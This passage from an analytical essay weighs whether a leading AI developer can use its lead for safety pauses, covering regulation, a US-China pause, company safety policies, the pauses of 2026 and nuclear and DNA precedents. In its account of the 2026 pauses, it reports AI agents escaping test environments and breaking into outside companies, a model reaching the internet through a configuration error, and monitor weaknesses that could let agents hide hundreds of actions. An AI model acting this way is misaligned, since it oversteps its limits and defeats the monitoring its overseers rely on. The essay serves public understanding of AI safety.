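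The project prefers the fourth, provided the government can do it well. Several independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an irreversible AI takeover in the coming period. In the project's example, which has three leading companies, the limit on the average estimate would be roughly 1% a month. That is an enormous risk to allow. For comparison, the project cites the American aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A company would not always have to slow down to stay below the limit, because it could use a safer design or withdraw a suspicious model.

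The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simpler options and working towards the fourth, using only one of options two and three. Gan's results suggest almost the opposite order while a foreign rival is racing. The risk limit and the rule on older models both make the leader's own systems safer, and without a rival they would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But they let a rival catch up just when systems are most dangerous, as the badly timed slowdown described earlier does. Minimum shares spread the delay more evenly.

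This is a warning about fixed rules more than a case against assessing risk. Gan's limit stays fixed as the rival catches up, while the AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up. His version also leaves out the safer designs that a good risk limit would encourage. The figures again assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with no rule, 86% with minimum shares, 97% with the rule on older models and 99% with the risk limit. Minimum shares still reduce the danger most, but they no longer prevent most of it.

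### What an agreement with China would add

An agreement between the US and China could provide more time than an American rule. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 29% if the US pauses alone for 12 months. But the two countries can pause for longer if they do it together, which lowers the chance to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. These figures, too, assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month pause is 79%.

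Each country would need to discover cheating in time to respond. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of doing so is enough to deter a secret programme at the start, because a country that gets caught ends up back in a race it would rather avoid. As computing power grows, a cheat needs less time to catch up, so inspections have to become more intensive. After about 19 months of a planned 36-month pause, inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If inspections cost half as much, they stay worthwhile until about month 32, after which a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan chose the values behind these dates for illustration.

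Such an agreement would take longer to arrange than an American law, since both governments would have to accept the inspectors and the rules. The AI Futures Project also warns that unused chips would pile up during a long pause, so AI could advance extremely fast if the agreement then collapsed.

### Enforcement and misuse

Every company would still gain by cheating on a common rule. The rule keeps the companies in the same order, so one that secretly went faster would improve its chance of winning just as it would without the rule.

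The AI Futures Project proposes auditors with about as much access as employees, along with protection for whistleblowers and heavy penalties. It expects companies to look for loopholes, such as selling computing power to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data and sells the data back. It would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as AI research, which may be hard when the same model writes code for every part of a company. Inspection is difficult, but a government can inspect its own companies much more easily than a foreign rival's.

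A government could also use the rule against companies it disliked. This worry is plausible because President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. The danger is greatest with a risk limit, because it depends on assessors' judgement and a company could not easily prove bias. Limits on computing power apply equally to everyone and are easier to check. A government might still overlook a favoured company's violations, but the evidence would be clearer. This is another reason to prefer minimum shares at first, even if a well-run risk limit would be better.

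### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Slowing down would shorten the American lead but not end it at once. The AI Futures Project points out that the US could speed up again if China came close. It also thinks China might adopt its own rules, and that experience with American rules would make a later agreement easier to run.

The option to speed up again is only useful if the US notices in time that China is catching up. A Chinese developer could keep its best model secret, and the American lead might shrink to a month or two before anyone was sure. If China's own research is stronger than the project assumes, the whole pause would also have to be shorter. A government that adopted a common rule would need good intelligence about Chinese progress, and it should plan to end the pause well before its best estimate of when China would catch up.

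China's response is also uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win could provoke a race. It warns that a race could end in a Chinese victory, a war or the loss of human control over AI. If the paper is right about China's intentions, an American rule could last longer than these calculations suggest. But intentions can change quickly, and China might decide that it could win if the US stood still for a year.

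## What developers promised, and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for safety reasons in 2026 while competing closely with each other. The longest pause in training was a delay of at least six weeks, and much of the company's work continued during every pause. Most of the pauses were for repairing security after an AI had got out of a test environment. The companies' written policies would not reliably make a leader with a short lead do more.

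### OpenAI's two promises

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it, but only if that project was careful and ahead. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

The promise is hard to apply when two companies are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026. OpenAI would have to decide that Anthropic was closer to the goal, was careful enough to deserve help, and would probably succeed within two years. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted to keep competing could reasonably doubt at least one of these.

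OpenAI may have dropped the promise anyway. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the ways the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles left the clause out, and concluded that the company would no longer step aside, though the Charter itself stayed on OpenAI's website.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework matters more for a leader because it ties safeguards to what a model can do, so a company near human-level AI would need stronger safeguards whether or not it had a lead. However, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the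 overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Suppose OpenAI is two months ahead and has stopped because it can't yet show that its newest system is under control. Two months later, a rival releases an equally capable system with weak safeguards, and OpenAI considers using the exception. If the danger is that criminals will use such a system for hacking, OpenAI's may add little, since they already have the rival's. If the danger is that the system will escape human control, OpenAI's is a separate danger, and an honest assessment should probably rule out the exception, but OpenAI would be making that assessment just as it lost its lead.

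### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the clearest promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic, regardless of the size of its lead, to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

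Anthropic adopted that policy in September 2023 and replaced the promise less than two and a half years later. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, the company no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

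GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes two reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

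According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. His 2022 essays had helped to spread the idea of spending a lead on safety. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that its promise was binding.

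The new rule is close to the strategy of spending a lead, since the company pauses when it is far enough ahead. It has the same weakness, because Anthropic would have to judge whether its lead was significant without knowing what its rivals had in training. Anthropic would also have a reason to believe that its rivals are close, since it could then avoid pausing, whereas the old rule gave it a reason to overlook danger.

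Amodei made a broader promise in his November essay. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He attached no condition about rivals, but he also gave no test for when that point had been reached. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognize it in time.

### Google DeepMind's framework

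Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version calls for a review of the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) before Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

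The reviews of internal use matter most near human-level AI, because a company can get much of the research benefit of a model without releasing it. A leader would have to satisfy its own reviewers before using such a system on a large scale. But these reviews govern how the company uses a model, so it could keep training a stronger one in the meantime. Google has also said that its adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

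A company two months ahead could probably comply with all of these policies and keep building, as long as its own staff judged the safeguards adequate.

### The pauses of 2026

The next table lists the main pauses and withheld releases. The last column refers to public test scores unless it names another source.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | What continued | Length | Trigger | Position afterwards |
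|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | Training and other releases | About 4 months | Dangerous cyber skills | Lost much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| From late July | OpenAI | Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | A more limited form of code execution, restored fairly quickly | Weeks; some runs were still stopped on 18 August | Break-in at another company | Ahead in early September |
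| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, tests and sales | 2 weeks | The same break-in and signs of critical cyber skills | Ahead in early September |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs, tests and sales | At least 10 days | The same | Ahead in early September |
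| Reported 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Other training and releases | Several weeks | Break-ins during cyber tests | About two points behind OpenAI in September |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Sales of released models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | Level with Anthropic in October |
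| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 Astra | Never released; successor came about 7 weeks later | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Level with Anthropic or slightly behind in November |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Sales, releases and other research | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | Too early to tell |
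| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models, and full internal use of one | Sales of existing models | Open-ended | Safeguards not ready | Too early to tell |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. The dates of the pauses come almost entirely from the companies themselves.

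Google is not in the table, although its models had a similar incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

### OpenAI's summer repairs

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then stopped the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work in turn before restarting it.

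A second reason to slow down came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra models might have critical cyber capability, the highest level on its scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that the company announced on 18 August. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with its own attacks, and extend its monitoring.

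In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. If it covered all of a company's research computing, the same chips would do about 83% as much of that computing. Under Gan's assumption about the returns to computing power, research would go about 9% slower, a delay of about a month over a year. The real delay is smaller because the monitoring does not cover everything. Still, a permanent safeguard like this could delay OpenAI more than either of its two short training pauses.

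The halt also affected safety research. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which implies that some of this work had been on hold too. The plans for spending a lead require AIs to do safety research, and OpenAI could not have its AIs do that while it didn't trust the environment they worked in.

OpenAI's reason for keeping its largest training run on hold was closer to the plans. It wanted more evidence from smaller runs and tests that its models were aligned before it went ahead. It started the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. That is enough time to check a safeguard or repeat a small experiment, but probably not to solve a problem that the experiment reveals.

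### Eleven days in September

The second training pause followed another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training and internal use. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found software flaws the company hadn't known about, moved from one system to another and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

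OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, twice as long as the pause itself, a competitor relying on OpenAI's public statements could have believed that the pause was still in effect. That would be a serious problem for companies trying to pause together, since each would need to know when the others had restarted.

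Outside checks were also incomplete. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

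Since then the company has turned some of the emergency measures into routine. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a rule against live internet access during frontier training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. This goes some way towards an aim OpenAI published on 28 September, in the last days of the pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledged that a full safety case was something to work towards.

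These reviews could cause further pauses without a break-in to prompt them. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a model had passed.

### The shelved model

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests Astra did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. KTVU reports that the company's own researchers raised the concerns.

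This decision hurt OpenAI's competitive position more clearly than the training pauses did. GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's strongest public model for about eleven weeks, from 3 September to mid-November, while Google and Anthropic both released stronger models. A company that cared only about its ranking would have been tempted to release GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning.

But a company can still learn from a model it withholds. OpenAI could study what had gone wrong and use the results in GPT-6.2 Astra. Capability work continued, and the public saw its results later.

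### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is the closest any developer has come to pausing in advance. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

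He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up three-quarters of a two-month lead. On public tests, though, Anthropic had no lead over OpenAI, so it could have argued that the February policy did not require it to pause, and by pausing it did more than it had promised.

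The work during the delay seems to mix security and alignment. Anthropic is moving staff to both and building computing systems that better protect model weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company found and repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. No one has shown how much alignment research the six weeks will produce.

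Tech Trenches points out that the stated purpose of the delay in Anthropic's October prospectus was to protect weights from theft. Amodei's later account includes the aim of improving alignment. He may have described the plan more fully, or Anthropic may have widened it, but the prospectus suggests that security came first.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside the company can check the pause, since only Anthropic knows its original and current start dates. The author still believes that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and that seems right. But a six-week delay to pretraining may slow Anthropic down by less than six weeks, because a developer can improve existing models for months without pretraining a new one and can use the extra weeks to prepare better data.

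### The 14-day wait

Anthropic added a rule that, for 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt.

The rule probably delays a developer little at present. If a new model makes research 25% faster than the old one did, using the old one for 14 more days loses about three days of progress. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would lose seven days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when AI is speeding up research fastest, which is near human-level AI. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose 30 to 45 days if research speed doubled.

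The wait also gives safety researchers access to the best model shortly before capability researchers get it. This resembles spending a small lead on safety with every new model. But two weeks is very little time to find out whether a model is scheming, and Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

### What company leaders asked for

By September, the heads of the leading companies were making requests similar to those in the Pacing the Frontier letter, which their employees had signed in July.

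*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman first raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers at an OpenAI company meeting, though agreement with them looked difficult. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Amodei also published essays that month.

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the US would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, regardless of what its competitors did, and OpenAI promised to match it.

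The evaluators could tell the public whether a pause was real, though they do not slow anyone down by themselves. Their access has turned out narrower than the companies first promised. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly because even a well-meaning company has valuable secrets to protect. If evaluators can't see training schedules, they can't answer the objection that Tech Trenches raised.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, in his public reply, accepted that a shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought it was worth it to keep people confident that US companies were developing AI responsibly. He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing did not mean an end to innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. In Fortune's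 *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moved. Five days later OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail it needed.

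On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, has no legal force and sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, so signing it would not reduce a leading developer's incentive to keep racing.

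Two months later, on the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for further restrictions. Amodei's second essay proposes a law that includes the longer waiting period. It rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

OpenAI's proposal would set a series of capability thresholds and require every developer to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each one. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company sees perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. OpenAI also promised to publish its own progress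 on perplexity over time.

If its competitors did the same, using the same text, the leader could estimate its lead much better than it can from product releases. The thresholds would also make companies stop at roughly the same level of capability. A lead would then be useful, because the first company to reach a threshold would have several months to produce its safeguards before the next company needed them. But the thresholds only bind a developer that accepts them, and neither company has committed to stop at one if the others do not.

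### Did stopping cost OpenAI its place?

OpenAI's ranking held up after the summer. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after starting its largest training run, and the model topped the Epoch Capabilities Index by two points. A developer can evidently pause for a couple of weeks and remain competitive.

However, the ranking is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed development. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's cyber skills on 7 August, so it had done much of the work on the model before the pause could have slowed it. Any lost progress would show up in later models. At its recent pace, the index rises about half a point in two weeks and about 0.4 points in eleven days, which is far too little to detect in scores this uncertain.

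Anthropic had caught up by October, but OpenAI's September pause can't have been the cause. Anthropic released its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, two days after the pause began.

Around the time OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic also suspended some of its own training and testing, after its models had broken into three organisations. If both leaders lose a few weeks, the gap between them need not change. Neither company has yet found out what happens when it pauses for several months while the other continues.

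In its November essay, OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". The claim is plausible, since eleven days without the company's best models would slow researchers who now rely on them, but OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize the loss because it was asking for rules that would bind its competitors too. The September shortage of computing power may have reduced the loss. OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 monthly plan because demand was so high, so it could sell at least some of the computing power that its researchers were not using.

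### How close the pauses came to spending a lead

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total. Under the Greenblatt and Larsen plan, a company with a six-month lead would stop for about four months. Judging by Gan's model, OpenAI's 25 days would have done little even if the company had taken them all at once and moved all the computing power to safety research.

No developer's pause in 2026 was both long and complete. OpenAI's September pause was the most complete, since it covered training, evaluation and tool use, but it was also one of the shortest. Anthropic held Mythos back for longer, but only from the public, and it went on training, using and selling other models.

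The reasons for stopping also differed from those in the plans. Each time, OpenAI had a particular fault to repair, could tell roughly when the repair was done, and would have risked another break-in by carrying on. A chief executive can defend such a pause to investors and staff fairly easily. A company near human-level AI might have to stop while its systems appeared to work perfectly, because it could not rule out that they were scheming. It would have no specific repairs to finish and no obvious date for starting again.

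Anthropic's delay is the best test so far, because no incident forced it. According to UNN, Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security and safety had not improved enough by January. Restarting on schedule would show little either way, since six weeks might have been enough for the work Anthropic had planned. Extending the delay while OpenAI kept training and Anthropic's next model fell behind would be much stronger evidence that a leading developer will put safety before its competitive position.

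## Earlier cases in which a leader held back or did not

Leaders in earlier technological races seldom stopped alone. Those who held back mostly did so together with their rivals, or delayed a release while continuing development. Some also badly misjudged how far ahead they were.

| Case | Who led, and by how much | Did the leader know? | Did it hold back? | Its position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
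| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | The US, over Germany, by years | Only from late 1944 | No | First to have the bomb |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | The US, over the Soviet Union, by four years | No, it expected about eight | No, but it offered to give up its bombs under international control | Lost the monopoly in 1949 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The US, over the Soviet Union | Broadly | Yes, with its rival | Still ahead, but slower to restart |
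| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few American laboratories, by months | Largely, because they published | Yes, with their rivals | Still among the leaders |
| Google's chatbots, 2021–22 | Google, in conversation; probably nobody by a clear margin overall | Apparently not | It held back release | Lost the public lead |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI, by roughly a year | Probably not | It delayed release by seven months | Kept its lead |

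### Los Alamos after the German threat

The US began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would have one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence reports to support this, and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew and had started earlier. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942.

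The Americans were slow to accept that they were ahead. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied that he could not treat this as final while any doubt remained. In November 1944 an Allied team captured documents in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that the British were right. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

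Work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined to deter Hitler, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist there to leave for this reason. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 memoir, he gives his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral worries about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

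The money already spent on the atomic bomb created pressure to show results. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites Leo Szilard's account of a conversation in which James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

The US still had a reason to build a bomb after the German threat ended, because it was still at war with Japan. But most of the people who had joined the project because of Germany stayed. An AI company that learned its lead was longer than it had feared might likewise find new reasons to keep going.

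### Four years of monopoly

The US tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials had expected their lead to last much longer. Groves predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks.

The professional forecasts were better but still wrong by years. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told Truman that the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. The CIA therefore expected the American monopoly to last about five more years, but it lasted just over one. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that analysts repeated the 1953 date in a report five days before the Soviet test.

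The analysts relied heavily on their belief that the West controlled the supply of uranium. The US and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, the West restricted exports of equipment, and prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. But it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

The analysts had good evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole US made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was to extract uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts trusted the surveys instead. They also based their timetable on American experience, although the Soviets had the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

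Chip restrictions could mislead an AI leader in the same way. A government that believed it had cut off a rival's computing power might discount signs of a large training run because it thought the rival lacked the chips for one.

Ord reports the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. By that estimate, the American nuclear monopoly would have lasted five or six years without spying, so spying shortened it by a fifth to a third. Soviet scientists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. In 1943, they learned from stolen information that natural uranium would work and that a reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb.

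Key ideas leaked from the wartime projects within about two months to two years, despite strict secrecy. Ord argues that if AI research leaks as quickly, a group that postpones safety work until just before the dangerous stage will have almost no lead left to use for it. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside capability research from the start.

The conclusion is sensible, but the Soviet case supports it less strongly than he suggests. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in October 1945, and they still needed almost four years to test one. They had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium on an industrial scale. An AI developer would likewise need time to use stolen ideas, though not to use a stolen model.

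The next lead was shorter. The US tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later. But most of that weapon's power came from fission, and the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. The second lead was therefore either nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet weapon counts as matching the American one.

### The offer to give up the bomb

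The US kept building atomic bombs while it had a monopoly on them, but it also proposed to give them up. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its negotiator at the United Nations, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no country could veto it.

The US and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should move first. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US would reduce its arsenal in stages under the Baruch Plan, each after a further step in international control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before any discussion of enforcement, and it refused to give up its veto. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan at the end of December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it.

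Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, as later saying that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and expected the same of Truman. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets kept up their programme and the Americans kept enlarging their arsenal throughout the talks.

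Researchers have since looked to the failure of the Baruch Plan for guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. The Soviet foreign minister made this complaint about Baruch's plan in 1946. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though it may be "tenuous and cynical", according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

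An American offer to pause AI with China would raise the same question of which step comes first. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, the US would stay ahead, so China might reject the offer. If the US stopped first and waited for China to accept inspectors, it would give up lead time for a negotiation that might fail.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The US had the most weapons and the most testing experience. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought the country needed more tests to stay ahead. President Eisenhower also saw a political advantage in stopping, and told his advisers in 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot.

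The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years, much longer than any pause in AI. It had no inspectors and did not bind France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the pause was delaying weapons development and endangering the country.

American scientists used some of the time for safety. They worried that an accidental detonation at one point in a weapon's conventional explosive might set off a nuclear blast. Between January 1960 and August 1961, Los Alamos secretly ran 35 experiments on this problem, using so little nuclear material that the nuclear energy released was tiny. It described them publicly in a 1987 report. The AI plans propose something quite close to this, since Los Alamos did about 20 months of useful safety work on existing designs while work on new ones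 slowed.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. Kennedy (1962) said in *President Kennedy on Disarmament and Testing* that it had tested more than 40 weapons in two months, after many months of secret preparation. A US official in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the State Department's published record, estimated that the Soviets had been making practical preparations since that spring. He thought it obvious that they had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

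The US resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets. It still had several times as many warheads as the Soviets, so the testing moratorium had not ended its overall lead, though the Soviets had gained from being ready to restart.

Kennedy concluded that the US could not risk another moratorium on nuclear testing without inspections. One reason, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, was that scientists could not be expected to keep preparing tests that might never take place. In January 1963, he postponed some tests during talks but ruled out another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). That August, the US, the UK and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones.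 CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the earlier moratorium as a partial success that later failed.

Other countries could detect most nuclear tests, but they could not see design work or preparations. An AI moratorium that covered only large training runs would have the same gap. The developer that used the pause to prepare best for its next run would gain most when training resumed. A leader that expects to restart in a hurry needs to keep a team ready, and that team is then unavailable for safety work.

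### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973 the American biochemists Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a practical way to move genes from one organism into bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that bacteria with new genes might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria.

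The people asking for the pause were leaders in the field and would have to observe it themselves. They could judge their position fairly well, because biologists published their results and new methods soon spread to other laboratories. Researchers appear to have complied almost everywhere.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Their rules called for secure laboratories and for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

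The pause gave scientists time to agree on rules, but much of the safety work came later. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama, for example, needed about a year to produce a suitably weakened strain. The rules remained in force after the moratorium ended, so experiments that required the strain had to wait until it was ready.

Restraint became harder once there was more to gain. By 1978 Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco, and a new company called Genentech were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The American guidelines required maximum containment for cloning the human gene, so a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory that could provide that containment. Genentech built its gene chemically, which the guidelines restricted much less, and announced success first. The rules had helped the competitor that found a way around the most burdensome of them,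 and a common rule for AI could easily do the same.

### Google before ChatGPT
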